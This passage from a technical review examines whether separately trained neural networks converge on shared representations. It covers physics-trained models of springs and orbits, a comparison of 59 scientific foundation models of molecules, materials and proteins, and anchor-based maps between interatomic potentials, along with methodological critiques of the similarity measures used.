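Fu and colleagues found, with some qualifications, that independently trained networks agree. They trained networks on four systems separately, using 50 seeds for each, and compared them directly. The weights differed considerably between seeds, but the networks tended to use the same subset of terms. For 512 states of a system, the researchers recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the prediction, then reduced these contributions to the one direction along which they varied most. Most pairs of seeds correlated strongly along this direction, though the sign was occasionally reversed.

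The correlation is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because it largely shows that all 50 networks learned to predict the same motion, as they were trained to do. The contributions add up to the predicted acceleration, and an appendix to the paper reports that the main direction in these systems corresponds mostly to the true acceleration.

The functions *S* themselves varied a lot. Drawn as contour maps, they included ellipses, parabolas, hyperbolas and nearly straight lines. For the spring, a short calculation is enough to produce all four. Suppose a network uses only the Hamiltonian rule, −*S*ₓ. Then *S* must be *x*²/2 plus some function of velocity, and since the rule only looks at how *S* changes with *x*, that function can be anything:

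| Function of velocity added to *x*²/2 | Contours | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *y*²/2 | Ellipses | Hamiltonian |
| −*y*²/2 | Hyperbolas | Lagrangian, with its sign reversed |
| *y* | Parabolas | Neither |
| Zero | Straight lines | Neither |

All four networks would make identical predictions, so the strong preference for Hamiltonian functions on the simple systems must come from the architecture or the training rather than the data. Fu and colleagues note that many of the functions lie near the border between the two types. The variants are at least easy to relate to one another, since they differ only by a function of velocity.

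These runs used different seeds but the same architecture, set of terms and training data. Preliminary tests suggested that larger networks agree more with one another, in line with the capacity hypothesis. Networks with convolution and attention trained much less stably.

### Force laws from a model of orbits

A list of terms built from derivatives of a single function already contains a good deal of mechanics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a general-purpose network learns without such a list. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It predicted positions in solar systems outside its training data with an *R*² above 0.9999.

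Johannes Kepler could predict planets too, by fitting ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. To find out which of them the transformer resembled, Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. It tests what a network falls back on when it has little data:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
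2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, and do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its predictions for two orbits should be about as similar to each other as the oracle's are. But the transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. This probe measures whether the network readily uses the state, which an ordinary probe does not.

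Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. The correct formula is *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², up to a constant. Five samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, none correct. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found the correct law all five times.

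All five formulas came from one fine-tuned network, so they are not evidence that separate training runs learn different laws. The network computes a single function of the orbit, so it does not literally contain five laws either. More likely, no short formula fits this function well, and the search returns whichever formula happens to fit each sample.

The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. The transformer was given only positions, and a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a sun. Fine-tuning did include two force values from each test orbit, from which a network could in principle work out the missing factor. The objection also doesn't apply to the force vectors, which Vafa and colleagues rescaled within each orbit so that mass dropped out. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths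 do depend on those masses. The results were nearly the same, and the search returned *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

Their explanation is that the network learned piecemeal rules that are enough to predict positions. They found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. Networks of five architectures all tended to treat different boards as more alike if they had the same legal moves. These networks showed a kind of convergence, but towards what the training task requires, which can be less than the full state of the world.

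### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing force to how Vafa and colleagues set up the transformer. Liu's team retrained smaller versions on simpler data, in which single planets follow elliptical orbits around a sun of fixed mass, with 100 positions per orbit.

Liu and colleagues first suspected the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that, in the published network, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an *R*² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on distance. More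 data helps, but in small experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Feeding in the coordinates directly removes this problem, but small errors then accumulate when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. Networks with both changes predicted orbits more accurately than the best ones that used bins.

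They still didn't encode the force precisely. What made the difference was context length, the number of past positions that the network can see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes at many points in each network and reported the best score:

| Positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they fix both where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step Δ*t*,

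next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × force per unit mass

Given a hundred past positions, the network can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The number of positions, a design choice, therefore determined which formulation the network learned, just as the strength of attention determined whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

The network with the longer context also made better long-range predictions, because a fit to many noisy points is more reliable than a step computed from two. But it encoded the force less precisely, which does not fit well with the idea that better models move towards the true mechanism. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that a network that had learned the force would perform better in situations outside its training data, where orbits may not be ellipses.

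The high score for force in the short-context network may also be partly automatic. By the formula above, the components of the force are approximately a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any layer that holds an accurate prediction alongside the two inputs, at least where the orbit curves little within a time step. Running Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test on these networks would be more convincing, because it would show whether the short-context one extrapolates by Newton's law. Liu and colleagues also report no repeated seeds, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the effect of context length is.

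### Maps between the variants

Across these experiments, the quantities that training or the system itself pins down tend to recur, and the rest varies:

| Study | Runs compared | What stayed the same | What changed | Map between the variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pendulum videos | Restarts, number not given | Number of variables | The variables | Nonlinear, learned from labelled data |
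| Fu and colleagues, springs, pendulums, gravity | 50 seeds per system, 1,000 for the sequence | Predicted acceleration, in accurate runs | Weights, *S*, sometimes the formulation | Known formula, if *S* is a true *H* or *L* |
| Vafa and colleagues, orbits | Five samples from one network | The network itself | Fitted force law | None known |
| Liu and colleagues, orbits | Different context lengths | The orbits to be predicted | Whether force or ellipse is easier to read | Known formulas, nonlinear |

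For the mechanical theories, the map is the standard conversion of a Lagrangian into a Hamiltonian, *H* = *yL*ᵧ − *L*. For the spring, *yL*ᵧ is *y*², and subtracting the Lagrangian *y*²/2 − *x*²/2 leaves *y*²/2 + *x*²/2, the total energy. In general, the result must then be rewritten in terms of momentum. The conversion uses a derivative, so it needs the whole function *S*, not just its value at one state.

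Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit are also interchangeable, given the planet's position and velocity. In units where the sun's pull at distance *r* is 1/*r*², a planet with speed *v* moves on an ellipse whose longer half-axis *a* satisfies 1/*a* = 2/*r* − *v*². For example, a planet at distance 1, moving at speed 1.2 at right angles to the line to the sun, follows an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.79 and 1.60. These stay fixed for the whole orbit, while the force falls from 1 at this point, the closest to the sun, to about 0.15 at the farthest, where the distance is 2.57.

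If one network's layer held only the ellipse and another's held only the force, the first would place all the points of an orbit together, while the second would group points from different orbits that lie at the same place. The two layers would share few nearest neighbours, and no linear map would turn one into the other. A physicist who knew both descriptions could connect them with a few lines of algebra by adding the missing velocity or position. Without that knowledge, a researcher would see a similarity score near chance and have no obvious reason to suspect that both networks described the same planets correctly.

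## Similarity scores across 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins

Researchers built the networks in the pendulum and orbit experiments to study them, but chemists and biologists also rely on many networks that separate groups trained for practical work. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, by Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares 59 of these practical models. The full paper dates from December 2025, and there are also two shorter workshop versions.

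The MIT team concludes that the models represent small molecules in very similar ways, and that interatomic potentials approach a single representation as they become more accurate. Shared training data and labels could explain much of this agreement, as could similarities among some test inputs that any model would capture. The study also found that models can agree closely on inputs that almost none of them handles well.

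### Where the training energies come from

An interatomic potential typically starts by giving each atom a list of numbers that depends on its element. Each layer then updates an atom's list using the lists and positions of the atoms within a fixed distance, usually a few bond lengths. The last step turns each atom's list into an energy, and the sum of these energies is the predicted energy of the whole structure.

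The energies in the training data come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating the energy of a set of atoms from how their electrons spread out. Solving the exact quantum equations for many electrons is impractical, so DFT works with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. One part of the energy, which reflects how electrons avoid one another, has no known exact formula in terms of the density. Chemists choose an approximate formula for it, called a functional. PBE is a common choice for crystals. For molecules, chemists often prefer hybrid functionals, which take longer to compute.

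PBE largely misses the weak attraction between the layers of graphite, for example, so potentials trained on uncorrected PBE energies should share that error.

### What the 59 entries are

| Group | Entries | Input | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interatomic potentials (Orb, UMA, eSEN, EquiformerV2, MACE, PET-MAD) | 34 | Elements and 3D coordinates | Mostly crystals with DFT energies |
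| Molecule models (MolFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT, Geom2Vec) | 4 | Mostly text strings such as SMILES | Collections of molecules, without DFT energies |
| General language models (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, GPT-OSS) | 9 | Text | The internet |
| Protein models (ESM and ProstT5 families, ProteinMPNN) | 11 | Amino-acid sequences or 3D structures | Protein databases |
| Random baseline | 1 | 3D coordinates | None |

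At most 50 of the 59 models are separately trained networks. The count includes a random baseline, each language model three times with different prompts, and two protein networks, ProstT5 and ESM3, once for sequences and once for structures. Many of the separately trained networks are different sizes or variants of the same design, including ten versions of EquiformerV2.

The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each of five collections:

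- QM9 holds about 134,000 small organic molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen.
- OMat24 holds more than 118 million inorganic materials, including many with their atoms pushed far out of equilibrium.
- sAlex is a varied selection of equilibrium crystals from a larger collection called Alexandria.
- OMol25 holds more than 100 million molecules, including biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes.
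- The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, determined by experiment.

For each structure, the researchers recorded the network's last hidden layer. In most of the networks, this layer gives one list of numbers per atom, which they averaged over the structure. Averaging let them compare structures of different sizes, but it can hide differences between models. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) drew two-dimensional maps of the same structures for four potentials. The maps looked loosely alike when each structure was represented by an average over its atoms, but had almost nothing in common when the representation also included the variation among those atoms.

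### Two more measures

The MIT team scored most pairs of models by CKNNA with *k* = 25 and some by distance correlation. They also used two measures that capture something different.

The intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of independent directions in which its points spread locally, regardless of how many columns the table has. The pendulum study estimated it by counting the points within a growing radius. Another method uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which are usually more nearly equal in higher dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 2^(−*d*), which is a half on a line, a quarter on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

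Information imbalance measures how well one model's neighbours predict another's. For each of *N* structures, take its nearest neighbour in model A and look up where that neighbour ranks in model B: 1 if it is also the nearest there, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Then

Δ(A→B) = (2/*N*) × the average of these ranks

The result is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also near in B. It is about 1 if they are no nearer there than random structures, because a random structure has an average rank of about *N*/2.

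Unlike the other scores, this one depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose model A encodes a crystal's volume per atom and its coordination number, while model B encodes only the volume. A crystal's nearest neighbour in A has nearly the same volume, so it also ranks among the closest in B, and Δ(A→B) is small. The nearest neighbour in B may have any coordination number. If its average rank in A is 10,000 out of 50,000, then Δ(B→A) is 0.4. The MIT team interprets a pattern like this to mean that A contains B's information.

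"Information" is a loose term here because the measure depends on distances. Like neighbour overlap, it can change when a network stores one quantity at a larger scale, even if the network encodes nothing new.

### Agreement within and across input types

On QM9, models that read 3D coordinates agreed strongly with one another, as did models that read text. The two groups also agreed with each other, clearly but less strongly. This agreement between groups is the most interesting in the study because the text models were trained without DFT energies, so shared labels can't explain it. However, both kinds of input include which elements a molecule contains, and a model needs very little chemistry to use that information.

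The full paper calls the representations of small molecules highly aligned. Both workshop versions call the agreement between input types "modest".

General language models did less well, particularly when given coordinates. In one example, Qwen3 received a molecule's atomic numbers and positions and mistook the accompanying formula for a malformed SMILES string. The MIT team describes the representations from this kind of input as near noise.

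The intrinsic dimension on QM9 was between about 5 and 10 for the models trained on molecules and materials, and much higher for the language models and the random baseline. The MIT team takes the narrow range as a sign of a universal representation, but two models can have the same intrinsic dimension and still arrange inputs differently. The two encodings of the oscillator, for instance, are both two-dimensional. The range may also come from QM9 itself, because any smooth encoding that keeps the molecules distinct should have about the same dimension as the set of molecules. Measuring the dimension of a simple hand-made description of the same molecules would test this.

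### Related proteins

Protein models had the most similar representations. Similarity scores between sequence-based and structure-based protein models were nearly twice as high as those for the best-matched pairs of small-molecule models.

Shared ancestry could explain why sequence models and structure models agree. Proteins with a common ancestor, called homologs, tend to have similar sequences and similar shapes. Horse and human haemoglobin will be neighbours in a sequence model because their sequences nearly match, and in a structure model because their shapes nearly match. The two models would then agree even if neither had learned how a sequence determines a shape. Shi and colleagues note that a protein's 25 nearest neighbours out of 50,000 could be its close homologs. They suggest comparing each model with a reference built only from sequence identity, the share of positions at which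 two proteins have the same amino acid.

The model list makes the problem worse. ProstT5 and ESM3 appear on both sides of the comparison between sequences and structures, so some of the agreement may come from comparing a network with itself. Several of the models were also trained on the Protein Data Bank, the source of the test proteins.

The nearly twofold difference is also between scores from two collections that may contain different numbers of close relatives, so it doesn't show that biology makes networks converge more than chemistry does.

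### Accuracy and agreement

The claim of convergence rests mainly on a comparison of interatomic potentials. The MIT team used 1,000 structures from OMat24 to test whether more accurate potentials were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium, a Meta model with about 1.4 billion parameters.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had to account for the different zero points of energies from different training sets. They fitted the DFT energies with a weighted sum of the number of atoms of each element and kept the remainders. They did the same with each model's predicted energies, using a separate fit for each model. A model's error was the average gap between its remainders and the DFT remainders. Subtracting the fits removes the part of the energy that depends linearly on composition and leaves the part that depends on how the atoms are arranged.

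Potentials with smaller errors had higher CKNNA scores with UMA Medium. On QM9, those with smaller errors were more similar to a different model, a version of Orb V3. The researchers measured this similarity with distance correlation, reasoning that nearest neighbours may mean less for molecules unlike those in the training data. But they used nearest neighbours to compare input types on the same molecules.

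The change of reference model weakens the idea that the models converge on a single representation. If all good potentials approach one representation, we should be able to pick one model in advance and find the trend towards it on every dataset.

Shared training data could produce the OMat24 trend even if models do not converge in general. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, and so were 14 of the other 33 entries for interatomic potentials, according to the list of training sets. Training on OMat24 should lower a model's error on OMat24 structures. It should also make the model more similar to UMA, because both have been fitted to the same energies. Analyzing these 15 entries separately would show whether accuracy still predicts similarity when all the models were trained on OMat24.

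The researchers also did not calibrate the scores by shuffling. Gröger and colleagues showed for vision and language models that calibration can remove a trend, and Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about the trend in this study. The concern may matter less here, because two representations that each effectively use 20 dimensions would have a chance CKA of only 0.02 on 1,000 structures. But the formula behind that estimate doesn't give the chance levels of CKNNA and distance correlation, so someone would have to measure those by shuffling.

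The MIT team checked whether the choice of *k* affected CKNNA. On sAlex, the scores rose as *k* went from 2 to 2,500, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Even 2,500 neighbours are only 5% of the 50,000 structures, and the score does not measure how the other 95% are arranged, so the team goes too far in inferring that its results also hold on a global scale.

### Two ways of computing forces

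One comparison within the Orb V3 family comes closer to a controlled experiment. Some versions output the forces directly, while the "conservative" versions compute them from the slope of the predicted energy, as physics requires. The conservative versions are also trained with a penalty that discourages the energy from changing when the structure is rotated. Both kinds have nearly the same number of parameters, and there is a version of each kind for each of two training datasets.

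The conservative versions' representations were very similar to those of MACE and EquiformerV2, whose designs build in rotational symmetry, while the direct versions' representations were only weakly similar to them. Since the training data and basic design were nearly the same for both versions, the physical constraints probably explain the difference. This is the study's best evidence that learning something true about the physical world makes networks more alike. However, the designers chose those constraints, so this is a more modest kind of convergence.

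The conservative versions differ in two ways, however, so the comparison can't show whether the forces or the rotation penalty matters more. Shi and colleagues also point out that Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no neighbour overlap between Orb V3 and MACE when they compared single atoms.

### Agreement through missing information

The MIT team found that weak models behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

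On OMat24, which resembles the training data of many of the potentials, weak models had dissimilar representations. Information imbalance was high in both directions, meaning that one model's neighbours were poor predictors of another's. This fits the Anna Karenina scenario, in which each weak model fails in its own way. Models also grouped more by training data than by architecture. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj, an older collection of 1.58 million structures.

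OMol25 contains large and varied molecules unlike anything in most of the potentials' training data. Almost all the models performed poorly on it, yet their representations were very similar. On this dataset, the models grouped by design instead of training data. The MIT team concludes that the models had collapsed onto a representation that lacks the information needed to describe these molecules. The more cautious of the two workshop versions also reports stronger agreement on unfamiliar structures than on familiar ones.

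Models could agree because they are missing the same information. Two networks that recorded only how many atoms of each element a molecule contains would agree perfectly about which molecules are similar, but neither could distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether. Both molecules consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, yet ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C.

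A high similarity score therefore can't show whether models have learned the same information or are missing the same information. Information imbalance can't either, because it compares models only with each other. In this study, the evidence that the models are missing information is their poor energy predictions. A more direct test would measure the imbalance between each model and a list of element counts. A value close to zero in both directions would show that the model encodes about the same information as those counts.

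The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* draws a comparison with a benchmark of scientific questions. On the hardest of these, different models often gave the same wrong answer, and the best models agreed most. The benchmark compared answers instead of representations, but it also shows that models can agree and still be wrong.

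The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also not sharp. OMat24 contains many distorted structures, so it only partly resembles MPtrj, and some models trained on MPtrj may be weak on OMat24 for that reason. If so, models' representations diverge on moderately unfamiliar inputs but converge on very unfamiliar ones, and nobody has measured where the change occurs.

### The case of MACE-OFF

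One potential, MACE-OFF, didn't fit the trend on small molecules. It predicts the energies of QM9 molecules accurately, but its representation had little in common with those of Orb V3, UMA or the other strong models.

The MIT team's explanation is that MACE-OFF has settled into a local optimum, a solution that works for a narrow range of molecules, while Orb V3 is close to a global optimum that other models approach. As evidence, they cite Orb V3's much better results than MACE-OFF's on GMTKN55, a benchmark that covers a wider range of chemistry than QM9.

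Training data may instead explain why most of the potentials agree on QM9 and MACE-OFF differs. Orb V3, which supposedly marks the global optimum for small molecules, was trained only on inorganic materials with PBE energies, as were most of the other potentials. MACE-OFF was trained on SPICE, a collection of molecules with energies from a hybrid functional. The MIT team also says that models tend to agree on unfamiliar inputs when they are missing the same information, and QM9's molecules are unlike the crystals most of the potentials were trained on but similar to MACE-OFF's training data.

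Chorna and colleagues used a linear map to predict MACE-OFF's features from those of MACE-MP, a sister model trained on crystals. They measured the reconstruction error, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and usually at most 1. On organic structures the error was 0.02, compared with 0.36 when predicting MACE-MP's features from MACE-OFF's. MACE-MP's features therefore encode nearly all the information in MACE-OFF's last layer, plus information that layer lacks. This is evidence against the idea that MACE-OFF has learned something that crystal models lack.

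This result supports the MIT team's view that MACE-OFF has learned something narrower, but not that it has learned something different. The same structure can still have quite different neighbours in the two models, because a linear map need not preserve them. The two MACE models share a design, so the result may not hold for Orb V3 or UMA.

### Shared crystals and shared formulas

Of the 34 entries that are interatomic potentials, 30 trained on MPtrj, sAlex, OMat24 or some combination of these. All 30 learned PBE energies for materials, although Meta's UMA models also trained on other kinds of data. Many OMat24 structures are distorted crystals from Alexandria, and sAlex is a subset of Alexandria. Two potentials with different training sets may therefore have learned from versions of the same crystals, labelled by the same approximate method.

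Shared training data doesn't guarantee similar representations, though. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) compared four potentials on crystals from the Materials Project, the database from which MPtrj was built. MACE and CHGNet, which trained on overlapping data, had a CKA above 0.8. Orb V2 also trained on MPtrj, but its CKA with each of the other three was below 0.4. This fits poorly with the claim that training data matters more than design on familiar inputs, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the comparison covers only four models and the score is uncalibrated.

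Steier's main experiment instead examines how much of a representation reflects composition alone. On QM9, six numbers (the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms) explain about 87% of the variation in polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. They explain about 39% of the variation in the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between the highest filled electron level and the lowest empty one.

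Steier took the representations of ten models, removed whatever a linear fit could predict from these six numbers, and tested how well a linear probe could still predict the gap. The probe explained between 0.08 and 0.53 of the variation. The training target made a large difference. For MACE, the share was 0.44 after training on the gap and 0.08 after training on energy. The models thus differed widely in how they arranged the information left after composition was removed.

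The MIT team removed the effect of composition from the energies but not from the representations, so models could agree just by grouping molecules with the same formula, as they could by grouping simulation snapshots of the same molecule. Steier's sample gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. Of its 2,000 random QM9 molecules, 1,931 fell into 150 groups, each with a single formula. In a sample of 50,000, those groups would average about 320 molecules each. With *k* = 25, two models that kept these groups together but ordered the molecules randomly within them would share about 25/320 of their neighbours, or 0.08. That is more than 150 times the chance level of 0.0005 after an ordinary shuffle.

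These figures are for neighbour overlap, but CKNNA uses the same neighbour lists and has the same weakness. Shuffling only among molecules with the same formula would correct for it, and so would removing composition before comparing the representations, as Steier did. Until someone does one of these, the agreement on small molecules could come mostly from their formulas.

### How universal the representation is

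The three versions of the study describe similar findings with different levels of confidence. One workshop version, which covers 49 models, reports "some hint" of convergence. The other, which covers roughly 50, reports evidence for it. The full paper calls the evidence strong and has "universally" in its title, but its abstract says that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure".

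The full paper is also inconsistent about small molecules. According to the abstract, models trained on different datasets represent them very similarly. In the discussion, information imbalance on the same QM9 molecules leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Models with the same training data almost always contained identical information, while models with different training data often contained information that did not overlap.

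The choice of measure may explain part of this. As the number of neighbours increases, CKNNA rises, which appears to show more agreement. Information imbalance also rises, but its higher values mean less agreement. Whether two models appear to share a representation of a molecule can therefore depend on the measure and the number of neighbours used.

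## Mapping one interatomic potential's representation onto another's

A map converts the numbers that one model computes for an atom into the numbers that another model computes for the same atom, whereas a similarity score only measures how alike the two representations are. If an accurate map exists, what researchers learn about one model's features carries over to the other.

Two groups tried to build such maps between interatomic potentials in December 2025, and their conclusions seem to conflict. A pair of researchers at Imperial College London reported that all the potentials share a geometry, while a group in Lausanne reported that each potential encodes chemistry in its own way.

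### Describing an atom by its resemblance to other atoms

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven models:

| Model | Training data | Rotational symmetry built in | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 small, medium and large | MPtrj | Yes | Slope of the energy |
| MACE-omat | OMat24 | Yes | Slope of the energy |
| Seven-omat (a SevenNet model) | OMat24 | Yes | Slope of the energy |
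| Orb V3, conservative | OMat24 | No | Slope of the energy |
| Orb V3, direct | OMat24 | No | Separate output |

Li and Walsh passed 27,136 crystals through every model, and each model produced a list of numbers for each of the 282,847 atoms. These lists can't be compared entry by entry, because a MACE list has 128 numbers and an Orb list has 256, and the order and meaning of the entries are arbitrary. Li and Walsh also plotted the atoms along each model's main directions of variation, and the plots differed even among the three MACE-MP-0 models, which share their training data and objective.

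Their remedy is the relative representation, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works like describing a house by its bearings to known landmarks, which two people can agree on even if their maps use different grids. The landmarks are particular atoms in particular crystals, called anchors:

1. Sort the atoms into 100 clusters according to their lists in one model, MACE-small, and pick a representative atom from each cluster.
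2. Look up the lists that every other model computes for the same 100 atoms.
3. Within each model, measure the angle between an atom's list **e** and each anchor's list **a**, using the cosine similarity cos(**e**, **a**) = **e**·**a** / (‖**e**‖ ‖**a**‖). It is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Replace the atom's original list with its 100 cosines.

Every model now describes an atom by 100 numbers, and the seventh number always means "how much this atom resembles anchor 7".

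A made-up example in two dimensions shows which differences the method removes. Model A places an atom at (3, 4) and two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the atom's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. Model B has the same layout rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, with the atom at (−8, 6) and the anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Its cosines are also 0.6 and 0.8. Model C has Model A's layout with the first coordinate multiplied by four, which puts the atom at (12, 4) and the anchors at (4, 0) and (0, 1). Its cosines are 0.95 and 0.32. The method therefore removes rotations and changes of overall size, but not stretching along one axis, even though a network's next layer could easily undo it.

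### What the seven models have in common

With only three anchors, plots of the new coordinates separated the transition metals from the halogens and from oxygen's group. The plots stopped changing at about 100 anchors. Li and Walsh then averaged the coordinates over all atoms of each element. In all seven models, elements from the same column of the periodic table lay near one another, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine followed a smooth path in that order. The models learned this chemistry from energies and forces, since none of them received the periodic table as an input.

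The scores are less uniform than the plots. The MACE variants matched one another with scores above 0.86 out of 1 when one model's coordinates were rotated to fit another's as closely as possible. Neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and close to zero between either Orb model and the models with built-in symmetry.

Li and Walsh define neighbour overlap more strictly than most studies. They divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms on the two lists, so two lists of ten with five atoms in common score 5/15, or 0.33, instead of the usual 0.5. A score of 0.38 corresponds to at most about 0.55 on the usual scale. Converting to that scale makes the MACE models look more alike, but scores near zero remain near zero.

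Neighbour overlap was also higher before the conversion to anchor coordinates. It can be measured without common axes because each model's neighbour lists come from that model's own distances. The mismatch in the original plots therefore came largely from the models' different axes, and the conversion lost some agreement that already existed. One likely reason is that 100 cosines cannot preserve all the information in 256 numbers.

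Here the broad layout matches but the neighbours mostly don't, which is the reverse of the pattern behind the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The scale of the test may explain this. Among 282,847 atoms, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 0.004%, compared with the closest 1% in the 2024 experiment on images and captions. At that scale, an oxygen atom's neighbours are other oxygen atoms in nearly identical surroundings, so the score depends on fine differences between them. The broad layout depends mostly on which element each atom is, which every potential receives as an input.

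The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under the same title, but the figures here are from the preprint. Kakar describes the journal version for the university in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, which also mentions seven models and the anchor method. The article states the result more strongly than the preprint, saying that the same periodic organisation emerges "regardless of architecture or training data". That fits the plots of elements but not the preprint's neighbour scores, which depend heavily on architecture.

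### How much of the agreement comes from the anchors

All seven models use the same 100 atoms as anchors, and each anchor has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the method builds in a little agreement. This affects only 0.04% of the 282,847 atoms. For the rest, the cosines match only if the models already arrange atoms at similar angles.

The choice of anchors matters more. Randomly chosen anchors gave looser and more lopsided layouts than those selected by clustering, particularly for the two Orb models. The clustering used MACE-small, so the anchors cover the range of atoms as a MACE model represents them. This could make the other MACE models look more similar to one another than they would with anchors chosen from an Orb model. Repeating the analysis with anchors chosen from each of the seven models in turn would show how large the effect is.

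As a control, Li and Walsh built a copy of MACE-small with random weights. Its anchor coordinates showed no visible chemical structure, so the projection doesn't create periodic trends by itself. However, the control relied on comparing plots, and it tests only one explanation. A model could still produce the periodic pattern if it learned that chlorine resembles bromine but kept almost nothing else about each atom's surroundings. A stricter control would describe each atom by hand, using its row and column in the periodic table and its number of neighbours, and score this description against the trained models in the same way.

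In another test, Li and Walsh removed the effect of composition by comparing two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which have the same formula. They represented each form by the average of its atoms' coordinates and subtracted one average from the other. This cancels what the forms have in common, so the difference vector reflects only how the model distinguishes two arrangements of the same elements. The cosine similarity between MACE-large's difference vector and those of the other six models ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. The two models from the same family as MACE-large, trained on the same data, scored only 0.46 and 0.40.

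By comparison, five of the six other models had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.87 with MACE-large when they represented a sodium–manganese–cobalt–nickel oxide in the same way but without subtraction. One pair of crystal forms can't settle the matter, but we would expect similarity to drop after subtraction if much of the agreement concerned which elements are present. Steier's results on molecules suggested the same explanation.

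### Stitching a reaction together

If the models share the same coordinates, a researcher should be able to combine parts of a calculation from two models. Li and Walsh tried this with the formation of barium titanate from its two binary oxides. They represented the reaction as the product's vector minus the sum of the reactants' vectors. They then made hybrid vectors, each with the reactants from MACE-large and the product from another model, and compared them with MACE-large's own reaction vector.

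| Source of the product | Similarity of whole reaction vectors, no mixing | Similarity of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-medium | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| MACE-small | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Seven-omat | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| MACE-omat | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Orb V3, conservative | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Orb V3, direct | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Li and Walsh conclude that models trained on different datasets can be combined, and they find it surprising that the conservative Orb model works better in a hybrid than the other models trained on OMat24.

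The result is mostly unsurprising, because the hybrid and the vector it is compared with contain the same two reactant vectors and so resemble each other whatever the product is. If all the compounds' vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the second model's product vector is unrelated to the first model's. The two reaction vectors still share two of their three parts, so their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67, which is as high as the direct Orb model's score.

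If the unrelated product vector is three times as long as the others, the similarity falls to 0.35. For the sodium oxide, the Seven-omat and MACE-omat vectors were about three times as long as MACE-large's, while the conservative Orb model's was less than half as long. The hybrid scores may therefore reflect little more than the lengths of the vectors. Real compounds' vectors aren't perpendicular, so 0.67 is only a rough baseline. A proper baseline is easy to compute by replacing barium titanate with a random compound.

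Engineers usually use "stitching" to mean feeding one network's intermediate activations into another network's remaining layers and checking whether the output is still correct. The test also stopped short of this, since it produced hybrid vectors but no model computed an energy from them.

The common coordinates helped diagnose a failure within one family of models. When a MACE model was trained further on copper alone, its vectors for gold atoms collapsed towards a single point, and the model then wrongly predicted that two gold atoms repel each other. A training method designed to preserve earlier knowledge kept the gold vectors in place and the prediction correct.

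### Predicting one model's features from another's

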